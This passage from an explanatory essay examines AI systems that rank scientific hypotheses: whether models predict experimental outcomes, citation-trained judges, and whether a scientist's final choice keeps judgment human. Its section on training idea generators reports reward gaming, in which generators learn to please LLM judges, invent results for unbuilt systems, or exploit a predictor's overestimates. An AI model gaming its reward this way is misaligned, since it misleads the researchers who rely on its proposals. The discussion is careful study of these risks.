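Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects the final gap could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the model's early lead disappeared, but much weaker evidence that the experts had better ideas.

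The early scores were also poor at putting ideas in the right order, which a ranking depends on. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated on most measures. Among the model's ideas, the ones that had seemed most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers.

Much of the change came from reviewers being able to check the results. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. The model also proposed studies that were too expensive. One of its ideas won praise for planning to have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs. The researcher used an LLM judge instead to save money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced human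 studies in six of the model's ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the overall result.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

If experts' ratings forecast results poorly, a model trained on past results might do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. A pair might be two methods of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task is to predict, from descriptions that omit the results, which idea did better on more of the benchmarks.

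They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for searching the literature, and tested it on another 1,585 pairs. They presented each test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25 per cent, and guessing once per pair and keeping that choice would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 52 per cent before training and 77 per cent after it.

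A model can seem to predict a result that it has already read. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the literature search to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons drawn from ideas that researchers had carried out but nobody had published. It got 21 right, or 64 per cent, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 78 per cent. Each of these comparisons set a new idea against an existing method, so the score should also be compared with that of a simple rule, such as always choosing the existing method.

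Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers for 45 of the harder pairs, all about language processing. Five researchers voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. The system's true accuracy on such pairs could be as low as 50 per cent, so its lead is only suggestive, but the experts' near-chance result is striking. They were judging ideas in their own specialities and took about nine minutes over each pair.

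The system relied on superficial features to some extent. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as being more specialised, and kept 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81 per cent on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 69 per cent where it pointed to the loser. This bias is far too small to explain the whole result.

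In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. Under the same two-order rule, it scored 77 per cent on language-processing tasks, while GPT-5 scored 61. GPT-5 and every version of the small model scored below 50 per cent on tasks from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties.

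The version that did best on those other areas, and on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, often gave poor reasons for its choices. It might pick an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues reply that newer methods often are stronger. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard that covers several years, but useless for ranking a co-scientist system's hypotheses, which were all written on the same day.

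### Predicting the size of an improvement

Newer models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, then ran the changed programs. Five models predicted each new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so predictions and results shared about half their variation. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

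R² can be used to estimate how useful a ranking would be. If predictions and results follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, an idea predicted to be z standard deviations above average will, on average, turn out to be r × z standard deviations above average. The best of 30 ideas is typically about 2.0 standard deviations above average, and so is the highest of 30 predictions. With an R² of 0.49, r is 0.7, so the idea that the model ranks first will, on average, be about 1.4 standard deviations above average. Choosing it captures about 70 per cent of the gain from choosing the best idea. For Kimi K3, that share is 36 per cent.

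Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't replace running them. All five models underestimated large effects, which laboratories would most like to find. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

The study may also overstate the models' ability to predict which ideas will succeed. The researchers wanted a wide spread of results, so they asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse. A real shortlist contains only ideas that somebody expects to help, and telling those apart is probably harder.

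### What a field goes on to publish

*IdeaTaste* compares proposals written by language-model agents with papers published later in four areas of AI. The agents could search only literature from before 2026, and the papers date from January to August of that year.

The comparison has two levels, the first of which measures how much the proposals and papers cite the same works. If a proposal and a 2026 paper each cite 40 works and share 10, they cite 70 different works between them, so their overlap is 10/70, or 0.14. The score pairs every proposal with the most similar paper, and every paper with the most similar proposal. A group of proposals can therefore score well only by covering the sources of the whole field.

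The second level concerns ideas. A language model summarises each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decides which parts of each 2026 paper also appear in one of the five most similar proposals. Rare matches count for more. If a share p of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of −log₂ p, so the weight is 1 if half of them match and 4 if one in sixteen do.

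Papers on the same subject differ from one another, so the researchers also scored the 2026 papers against each other to get a human level for comparison. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on reading and 18 per cent on ideas. The figures below are for machine learning systems, and each agent had received a topic.

| Share of 2026 papers matched on | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
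|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 43% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4% | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| Research plan | 7% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Approaches are harder to match partly because they are more specific. People can solve the same problem in different ways, and even the human papers rarely shared an approach. In one published example, large models load parts of themselves from slow memory when needed. The human paper's method retrained the model to reuse recently loaded parts. A proposed method for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. The proposal counts as a miss on approach, but the comparison does not show that it would have worked less well.

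The human level is also a demanding standard, because a paper from August 2026 could build on one from January, while the agents were given nothing later than December 2025. Four of the six models may have seen the 2026 papers in training, but this seems not to have helped them, since the two older models, which could not have seen those papers, matched more human ideas.

### Does matching the field mean having better ideas?

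The researchers also had eleven reviewers rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which. The table shows those ratings beside the idea-matching scores from one of the test's four set-ups, in which the agents could read each other's proposals. The matching scores are averages across the four research areas.

| Source | Match with 2026 ideas | Reviewers' overall rating out of 100 |
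|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| People | 12.3% | 49.5 |

The models' ranking by how well they anticipated the field is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by reviewers' ratings. The model that best anticipated the field wrote the proposals that reviewers liked least. There are only six models and 16 rated proposals from each, but this result makes it hard to treat the match as a measure of taste.

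Vagueness could explain the pattern, because a broad proposal overlaps with more papers than a precise one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 52 topics in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* An older open model, Qwen2.5, outscored GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, according to a separate check. The researchers could not establish how much of its advantage came from breadth.

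To check whether *IdeaTaste* was penalising good ideas that the field had overlooked, the researchers compared reviews of matched and unmatched proposals. Reviewers gave the unmatched ones a lower chance of success (47 points out of 100, against 54), and the researchers conclude that these were weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. The other ratings support this less well, because the two groups scored almost the same overall (38 and 39) and both averaged 45 for the value of their contribution. Expected success is also the kind of forecast that failed in the execution study. The reviewers also labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as machine-written, so many of the reviewers were probably not judging blind in practice.

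*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) measures an idea's success by prestige as well as citations. It scores each idea by the most successful later paper that resembles it, with 60 per cent of the weight on citations and 40 per cent on publication at a leading conference. An LLM judge's ratings showed no overall difference between ideas from a system that searched the literature and ideas from one that didn't, but the first group's HindSight scores were 2.5 times as high. Among the ideas from the system that searched, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29).

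Jiang infers that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some of the ideas were certainly vague, such as a general "game-theoretic framework" that the judge gave 8 out of 10 and that matched no later work. But a judge that measured novelty perfectly could produce the same correlation. Most papers take small steps from earlier work, so an idea unlike earlier work will usually be unlike later work too. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure how well a system anticipates real trends.

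A further difficulty for anyone who wants to use such a system is that a matched idea is one that people had without it. A laboratory that received the idea in 2025 would have gained a head start of some months. An idea that nobody else would have had scores zero, even though it could be worth much more.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, looked at single projects. They gave eight models the goal and results of each of 19 recent machine learning papers and asked them to choose between a next step the paper's authors had recommended and one borrowed from a similar paper. Individual models chose the recommended step in both orders for 45 to 67.5 per cent of the 80 pairs. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose it 61 per cent of the time.

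A rule that picked whichever option was worded more like the rest of the paper would have scored 80 per cent, more than any of the models. High agreement with authors may therefore require little judgment. Because the borrowed step could be better than the authors' choice, Trehan and Chopra report the models' disagreements as preferences instead of errors. When authors wanted to apply or refine a method and the models consistently disagreed, the models often picked a test of the method at larger scale or in more settings.

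### Learning taste from citations

Citations offer far more training data than experiments or expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, which they measure by expected citations. They argue that citations are a community's verdict, and that taste has always depended on the shared verdict of qualified judges.

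The dataset contains about 720,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair are from the same field and have similar dates, but one received significantly more citations. A language model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to rewards more likely. The judge that did best overall on the main test has 30 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy, again with each pair shown in both orders.

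| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Other fields, after training on computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |

What the judge learned clearly carries over to later papers and, more weakly, to other fields. Two facts limit what this means for ranking hypotheses. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without this training, so current models already have much of this ability. Judging a shortlisted hypothesis is also harder than the task Tong and colleagues set, because the hypothesis has no findings yet, while an abstract normally reports them.

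Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove that advantage. They extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, left out the results, and sorted the papers into five bands by citations per year. Their trained model put 48 per cent of test papers in the right band and 91 per cent within one band of it. GPT-5 put 28 per cent in the right band, and guessing would put 20 per cent there.

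Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, which lets a judge succeed by recognising popular topics. Kale and colleagues' own training data has a similar weakness. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the model can get much of its accuracy by learning which goals attract citations. That knowledge would not help it rank hypotheses for a single goal.

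### From each measure to significance

In the scoring formula for the leukaemia hypotheses, even a perfect predictor of experimental results would supply only p, the chance of success. Somebody else would still have to set the values U and V. A benchmark can also hide the question of value, because its designer has already decided what counts as an improvement.

Citations seem to come closer, since researchers cite work that they found useful. But the count also depends on how many people are writing. Suppose every paper in a field cites 30 of the field's papers from the year before. If the field stays the same size, each paper receives 30 citations on average, whatever that size is. If the field doubles every year, the average is 60. Papers in fashionable, growing fields therefore collect more citations even if they are no more useful to each reader.

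A field's size limits how many citations its best papers can get. Kale and colleagues' top band starts at 40 citations a year. In a speciality that publishes 35 papers a year, a paper could not reach that band on citations from within the speciality, even if every other paper cited it. Kale and colleagues adjust for a paper's age but not for its field. Li and Jacobson (2026) also decided against adjusting for field in *MIRAI*, which predicts five-year citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. They argue that the available field labels are too coarse and that a model can learn the field from the text. That is reasonable for predicting citations, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual counts. But a system that uses such predictions to choose topics can raise its score just by switching to a topic that more people publish on.

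Tong and colleagues have the best answer to this objection. They compare papers only within a field and period, and the benefit of training persisted when both papers came from the same academic or covered very similar topics. Fame and fashion therefore can't account for everything the judge learned. But a judge trained on such pairs isn't trained to compare fields, so its training provides no basis for deciding whether a hospital should spend its money on leukaemia or on a rare disease.

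Some valuable work would score poorly on both uptake and citations. A treatment for a disease that few laboratories study has few possible citers, and the patients don't write papers that could cite it. Those patients would have a representative in Kitcher's ideal discussion. A decisive negative result may end a line of research and leave hardly anyone to cite it. Work that becomes important after twenty years looks like a failure after five years, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Kale and colleagues accept that citations can reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant ways of thinking, but they defend citations as a noisy signal that is available in bulk.

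### Training a generator to score well

A flawed measure does more harm once a system is trained to score well on it. Tong and colleagues used their judge to train an idea generator. The generator is given a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair of them, and each idea's share of wins becomes its reward. A panel of three other language models rated the trained generator's idea above the original generator's for 81.5 per cent of the papers.

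In a control experiment, a judge with no citation training supplied the rewards, and the panel still preferred the trained generator 73 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore didn't depend on citations. The generator may have learned partly to write proposals that language models favour. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

Kale and colleagues also trained an idea generator. A panel of three OpenAI models compared its ideas with the idea in the original paper, and the share judged impactful rose from 31 to 52 per cent with training. The share rose from 3 to 20 per cent under the strictest model and from 53 to 82 per cent under the most lenient, so the direction is consistent but the level depends heavily on the judge.

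Such training can encourage proposals that resemble the summaries of highly cited papers, including their reported results. In one example published by Kale and colleagues, the goal was to detect fake faces, such as a photograph held up to a camera. The trained generator produced a proposal for a detailed, named system, including the claim that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although no one had built it. The proposal is more concrete than the untrained model's, as Kale and colleagues point out.

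Rewarding a generator for experimental results would rule out invented results, but it can still narrow the range of ideas. One of the projects in Trehan and Chopra's test had trained a generator on the measured results of its own ideas. The average result improved but the best one did not, and the generator increasingly produced simple ideas that were easy to run. A better average helps little if a scientist will test only the top few hypotheses and the best one is no better than before. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites a method that uses fewer resources by rewarding predicted results instead of real ones. If the predictor is as imperfect as those Bansal and colleagues tested, a generator could also earn rewards by finding ideas whose results the predictor overestimates.

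Wide use of these systems could make the citation measure look better than it is. If many laboratories took their topics from generators trained on citations, they would write more papers on those topics and cite one another. The judge's predictions would then come true partly because people had followed them, and its accuracy on later papers would rise even if it had become no better at identifying which questions matter.

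## Does a human final choice keep the judgment human?

Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked leukaemia drugs and chose five for laboratory testing, so no drug was tested on cells without a specialist's approval. But the system's ranking had already determined which drugs they could choose from. The oncologists may have made the whole judgment about which drugs were worth pursuing, or only the last part of it.

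The argument that scientists delegate this judgment has four premises:

1. Scientists test only the hypotheses they read.
2. The ranking settles which hypotheses they read.
3. The ranking applies criteria and weights that they did not fully set.
4. They cannot cheaply check what the system left out.

If all four are true, the system makes part of the judgment even when a person makes the final choice. Having the authority to choose doesn't show that the person made the whole judgment. A minister who signs whatever list of appointments her officials bring her has full authority over the appointments, but she may not have chosen any of the people on the list.

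### Do scientists test only what they read?

Scientists also test ideas that no system gave them. In the liver study, Peltz added two targets of his own to Co-Scientist's three. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked it to refine or evaluate it.

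The premise is therefore true of the system's hypotheses but not of everything a laboratory does. However, those hypotheses compete with the laboratory's other ideas for bench time. Researchers who spend a month testing a drug from the shortlist can't use that month to test an idea from last week's seminar, so a persuasive shortlist can displace ideas that were never in the tournament.

### Does the ranking settle what they read?

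Gottweis and colleagues report that in one of the leukaemia studies, a search for new drug combinations, an expert clinician wrote the goal in less than an hour. After the system had run, reviewing its proposals and selecting some for the laboratory took about three hours. The liver and bacterial studies required similar amounts of people's time, and the scientists involved said the system did work that would otherwise have taken them days or weeks.

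Much of that saving comes from proposals that nobody has to read. At six minutes per proposal, the pace set for the researchers in *TASTE*, a reviewer could read 30 proposals in three hours. Reading one proposal for each of the 2,300 approved drugs in the developers' wider search for cancer treatments would take 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. Six minutes is a low estimate, since the full output for the drug KIRA6 runs to several pages of mechanisms, doses and planned experiments.

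A scientist can get around the ranking to some extent. Co-Scientist groups similar hypotheses, so she can browse by subject, or she can start at number 200. But order influences readers even when everything on a list is equally easy to open. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied the weekly email that announces new working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Although the papers were in effectively random order, economists were about 30 per cent more likely to view, download and later cite the one listed first. Someone reading a list meant to put the best first has a much better reason to stop early than these economists, who had no grounds for thinking the first paper was the best.

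### Whose criteria, and in what order?

The oncologists had their own criteria. They preferred drugs that act on several processes at once, particularly inflammation, metabolism and uncontrolled growth, because these processes contribute to relapse and resistance to treatment. But they would not have seen a drug ranked 31st, even if it acted on all three.

They could have written the preference into the goal. That would have helped, but a scientist can't verify that the model gave it the weight she intended. Robin's drug judge instead follows priorities inferred from specialists' choices. These are human priorities, but not necessarily those of the laboratory using the system.

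But "did not fully set" is an easy condition to meet, because a scientist who chooses alone also uses standards she absorbed from her teachers and funders. The premise matters only if the system's weights produce a different shortlist from the one her own would have produced. As the example of the hospital and the institute with their three leukaemia hypotheses showed, that can easily happen when candidates differ in kind. It is less likely when every candidate is an existing drug for the same disease.

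### Can they check what was left out?

Co-Scientist logs all its activity and stores a reasoning trace for its decisions, including safety reviews, so in principle an auditor could find out why a hypothesis failed. But the system withholds hypotheses from the scientist if it flags them as potentially unsafe, for good reason, and Google has published prompts and pseudocode but not the full source code. Other developers are often no more open. Ding and colleagues found that developers had released code for 83 per cent of the 24 working systems examined, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

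Going slightly further down a ranking can also mean reading many more candidates. In their search across 34 cancers, Gottweis and colleagues scored 40,696 pairs of a drug and a cancer from 1 to 5, and only 1,778 pairs scored 4 or 5. Lowering the cut-off score from 4 to 3 would have admitted 8,251. From the 1,778, the researchers kept those for which a separate database, DepMap, gave a probability of at least 0.99 that the cancer cells depend on the drug's target gene.

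Reading a sample takes much less time. A scientist could read 20 randomly chosen rejects in two hours, at six minutes each. If one reject in ten deserved a test, she would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, even though the 2,270 rejects would include about 23 good drugs. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. If the rejects are available, a scientist can quickly discover that a filter is rejecting good ideas on a large scale, but finding a single excellent idea among them takes far longer.

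### Counting the choices

Bits, the units of information theory, give a rough way to compare how much each stage narrowed the options. A choice between two options takes one bit, a choice among four takes two, and a choice among N takes log₂ N.

| Choice | Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One cancer out of 34 | 34 | 5 |
| 5 drugs out of a shortlist of 30 | 142,506 | 17 |
| 30 drugs out of 2,300 | about 2 × 10⁶⁸ | 227 |

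If the system had cut 2,300 drugs to 30 and people had then cut 30 to five, people would have made about 7 per cent of the selection, measured in bits.

This exaggerates the system's share. Any pharmacologist could exclude many of the 2,300 drugs. If 100 were plausible, picking 30 would take 85 bits, and if only 35 were plausible, it would take 18 bits, about the same as the specialists' final choice. The system also didn't do all the narrowing, because people had compiled the list of drugs and the developers used DepMap as a filter in the wider search.

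The 227 bits reflect how many different shortlists were possible, and therefore how much the system's criteria could have affected the result. But bits don't measure judgment. Drawing 30 drugs at random would also take 227 bits, while choosing to work on leukaemia instead of another cancer takes only five, though it may be the most important choice in the table for patients.

### The case that scientists still decide

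Google says the scientist directs the whole process. Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist operates under continuous expert oversight, so that "final decisions are always made by scientists exercising their expert judgment". On this view, a ranking is advice that the scientist can ignore. She also sets the goal, can change the criteria and can enter her own hypotheses. Google DeepMind calls the system a partner in research, not a replacement for scientific expertise.

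Outside observers describe the arrangement similarly. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, writes that researchers set the objectives and decide which proposals warrant an experiment. According to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), "scientist in the loop" means that researchers regularly apply their judgment to direct the system, which is much more than approving its results at the end. Zitnik proposes the same division for future systems that learn from their own experiments, in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

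The veto is valuable because a specialist can stop a foolish hypothesis on the shortlist before it wastes money or harms anyone. But she can veto only the hypotheses that reach her, so her veto cannot rescue good ideas that the system ranked too low.

The better reply to the delegation argument is that the scientist sets the goal. When she asks for existing drugs against leukaemia, she has already decided that leukaemia matters and that, for now, a treatment matters more than an explanation. If the candidates differ mainly in how likely they are to work, the system is judging plausibility, and she has kept the judgment of significance. This is close to Kitcher's division of labour, in which experts supply the probabilities.

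The reply is weaker the more the goal leaves open. Even two leukaemia drugs can differ in whom they would help. In a separate analysis that the researchers requested, Co-Scientist suggested that binimetinib might suit frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. Those patients have few options, so a drug that works for them may be worth more than one that works slightly better for patients who have several. A tournament that ranks the drugs mostly on evidence and novelty has no set way to weigh that difference. The reply weakens further when the request is broader. Robin received only the name of a disease, and its choice of assay determined what would count as a promising drug before anyone saw a list.

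Google DeepMind has also described the ranking as help with the scientist's judgment. Its essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, says that most scientists have plenty of ideas, that the challenge is knowing which to pursue, and that agents are starting to help with this. A scientist can accept help with a decision without giving it up, but if the ranking makes real progress on this problem, it is hard to argue that it leaves the scientist's judgment unchanged.

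### A search engine, a grant panel or a junior colleague?

People who find the worry overblown often point out that scientists have always relied on selections made by others.

Co-Scientist's ranking resembles a search engine's in the effect of order, as the economists' email suggests, but a discarded hypothesis is harder to recover than a low-ranked page. Few scientists feel that a search engine has taken over their thinking, though it ranks millions of pages by a formula they have never seen. A paper on the tenth page of results still exists, other people cite it, and a different query will bring it up. A hypothesis that Co-Scientist generated and discarded may exist nowhere else, and another run may not produce it again.

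A grant panel is a closer match, because it decides which projects go ahead, using criteria the applicants didn't write. Panels are also unreliable. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones. So a critic can't fault an LLM judge merely for being inconsistent. But applicants can read a funder's criteria, receive comments, revise and try another funder with different tastes, whereas a hypothesis that loses in a tournament has no one to resubmit it. Governments also openly delegate this judgment to panels and then argue about who should sit on them.

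The most favorable comparison for Co-Scientist is with a junior colleague who reads for a month and comes back with the five best ideas. Senior scientists often rely on such colleagues and still regard the resulting project as their own. This works because they know the colleague's leanings, such as a distrust of animal models or a love of mitochondria, and can ask her what she left out and why. Users can question Co-Scientist too, and over time they may learn its habits. But junior scientists learn to judge for themselves partly by doing this reading, and a laboratory that stops assigning it to them loses that training. Google DeepMind acknowledges the risk that agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgment needed to use agents well, and suggests periods of training without them.

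There is also only one of her. The model that shortlists ideas for one laboratory may be doing so for a thousand others.

All three comparisons show that delegation is ordinary, but they are still cases of delegation. They suggest that it is acceptable when the person delegating can find out how the choice was made and can go elsewhere if she dislikes it.

### What advice does to the person who decides

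Experiments in other fields suggest that it is hard for a scientist to correct for the system's selection by reading the shortlist critically. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Expertise helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still changed the radiologists' ratings, even though the final choice was always theirs.

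People don't always defer to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that most people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person, but professionals who regularly made forecasts gave such advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. A leukaemia specialist might therefore trust a good ranking too little. None of these results transfers directly to ranking hypotheses, though, because a radiologist has the image in front of her, whereas nobody can see from the text of a hypothesis whether it is true.

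Written rationales may not protect the reader either. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can also mislead when the recommendation has some merit, as it did with KIRA6. Co-Scientist's rationale was that the drug would be especially effective against leukaemia cells with a particular mutation, and its proposed test used MOLM-13, a cell line with that mutation. In the laboratory, it took 1,750 nanomolar of the drug to halve the viability of MOLM-13 cells, almost ten times the concentration needed for the non-leukaemic control cells. The drug did work well on a different leukaemia line, at 10 nanomolar. An oncologist who chose KIRA6 because the rationale convinced her would have picked the most successful of the three new candidates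 for a reason that the experiment did not support.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett give the best-known account of this danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool explains it fluently. They may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can handle. And they may believe the tool is objective when it reflects the standpoints of its data and its makers. A shortlist especially encourages the second illusion. Language models hardly ever propose that an effect is absent, so a list of thirty varied hypotheses can look like a broad survey while missing that whole class. Messeri and Crockett draw on psychology and anthropology and didn't test scientists, so they identify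 illusions to look for without measuring how often they occur.

Researchers could measure how the order of Co-Scientist's list affects scientists' choices by giving some scientists the list in ranked order and others the same list shuffled. If both groups chose the same hypotheses to test, the order would have had little influence, although the system would still have determined which hypotheses were on the list.

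A November 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), should carry no weight on this question. It reported that an AI tool had helped materials scientists most when they were good at judging its suggestions, but MIT later declared that it had no confidence in the study's data or findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

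In everyday use, scientists accept much of ChatGPT's output without further discussion. Liao and colleagues found that they followed up on the output, for instance to ask for a check or a revision, after about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request required greater expertise, as one would want. Scientists can also check an answer without mentioning it in the chat, so they may have checked some of the remaining two thirds as well.

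### What it does to the spread of research

The range of hypotheses a field tests could narrow even if every scientist chose freely from her shortlist. Suppose ten laboratories each test five drugs picked at random from the same list of 30. Together they will test about 25 different drugs on average, compared with about 46 if they had picked from the same 300 plausible drugs. Their goals and their runs of the system would differ, so the actual narrowing would be smaller, but models tend to produce similar ideas across separate runs.

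Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in an experiment with short stories, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative on average, so each writer had a good reason to use the ideas. But the stories also resembled one another more, which made the collection poorer.

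The largest study of science itself, Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, found a similar pattern. It used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent drop in scientists' engagement with one another's work. AI-assisted research had moved towards areas rich in data.

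The study did not test ranking systems. The papers in it date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six natural sciences, according to Physics World, so most of the AI in them did things like classify images or predict structures. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics were also more likely to find AI useful. But the mechanism Hao and colleagues propose would apply to rankings too. A ranking system that rewards existing evidence will favour well-studied questions, and each scientist who follows it gains while the field loses variety. Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could make research directions more uniform.

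A growing queue of untested ideas makes the ranking more powerful. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI helps less with work at the bench, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If a laboratory can test ten ideas, even a terrible ranking can exclude only half of a list of 20, but with a list of 1,000 the ranking determines which 99 per cent go untested.

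The survey records what scientists perceive and doesn't show that AI caused the backlogs. A longer queue also has a benefit, since the ten best of 1,000 ideas should be better than the ten best of 20, but that benefit depends entirely on somebody being able to identify those ten. Google DeepMind raises the same problem on a larger scale when it asks how national funding strategies should respond if agents one day propose the top hypotheses for an entire field, with very expensive plans for testing them.

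### Remedies

Developers could let scientists, rather than the model, decide how much each criterion counts. If the system reported a separate score for each criterion and combined the scores with a simple formula, a scientist could adjust the weights with a slider and watch the order change. Writing the weights into a prompt is less dependable, because LLM judges' preferences change when someone merely rewords the question. Adjusting the weights can't improve the scores themselves. Models' ratings of importance did little to predict experts' choices in *TASTE*, so it would be better for people to rate importance. Co-Scientist already groups similar hypotheses, so a scientist could rate the importance of ten groups in an hour instead of reading hundreds of proposals.

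Testing a few low-ranked hypotheses would show whether the ranking works. A laboratory that tests five drugs at a time could draw one of them at random from outside the shortlist. This answers Kitcher's objection to choosing by lottery, because the other four tests would still go to the favourites. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery to choose among eligible proposals for its exploratory grants. In a survey of applicants by Liu and colleagues, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), 63 per cent found this acceptable, though acceptance is not evidence of better science. A fair comparison might require 42 low-ranked drugs, which would take one laboratory 42 batches at one random pick per batch, so laboratories would have to pool their results.

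Using several models as judges can dilute the bias of any one of them. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues found that a panel of three smaller models from different companies agreed with people better than a single large model did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The models were grading answers to questions, which is easier than judging hypotheses. Models on a panel also share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. A panel may therefore be most useful when its models disagree about a hypothesis, because the system could then send that hypothesis to a person, whatever its rank.

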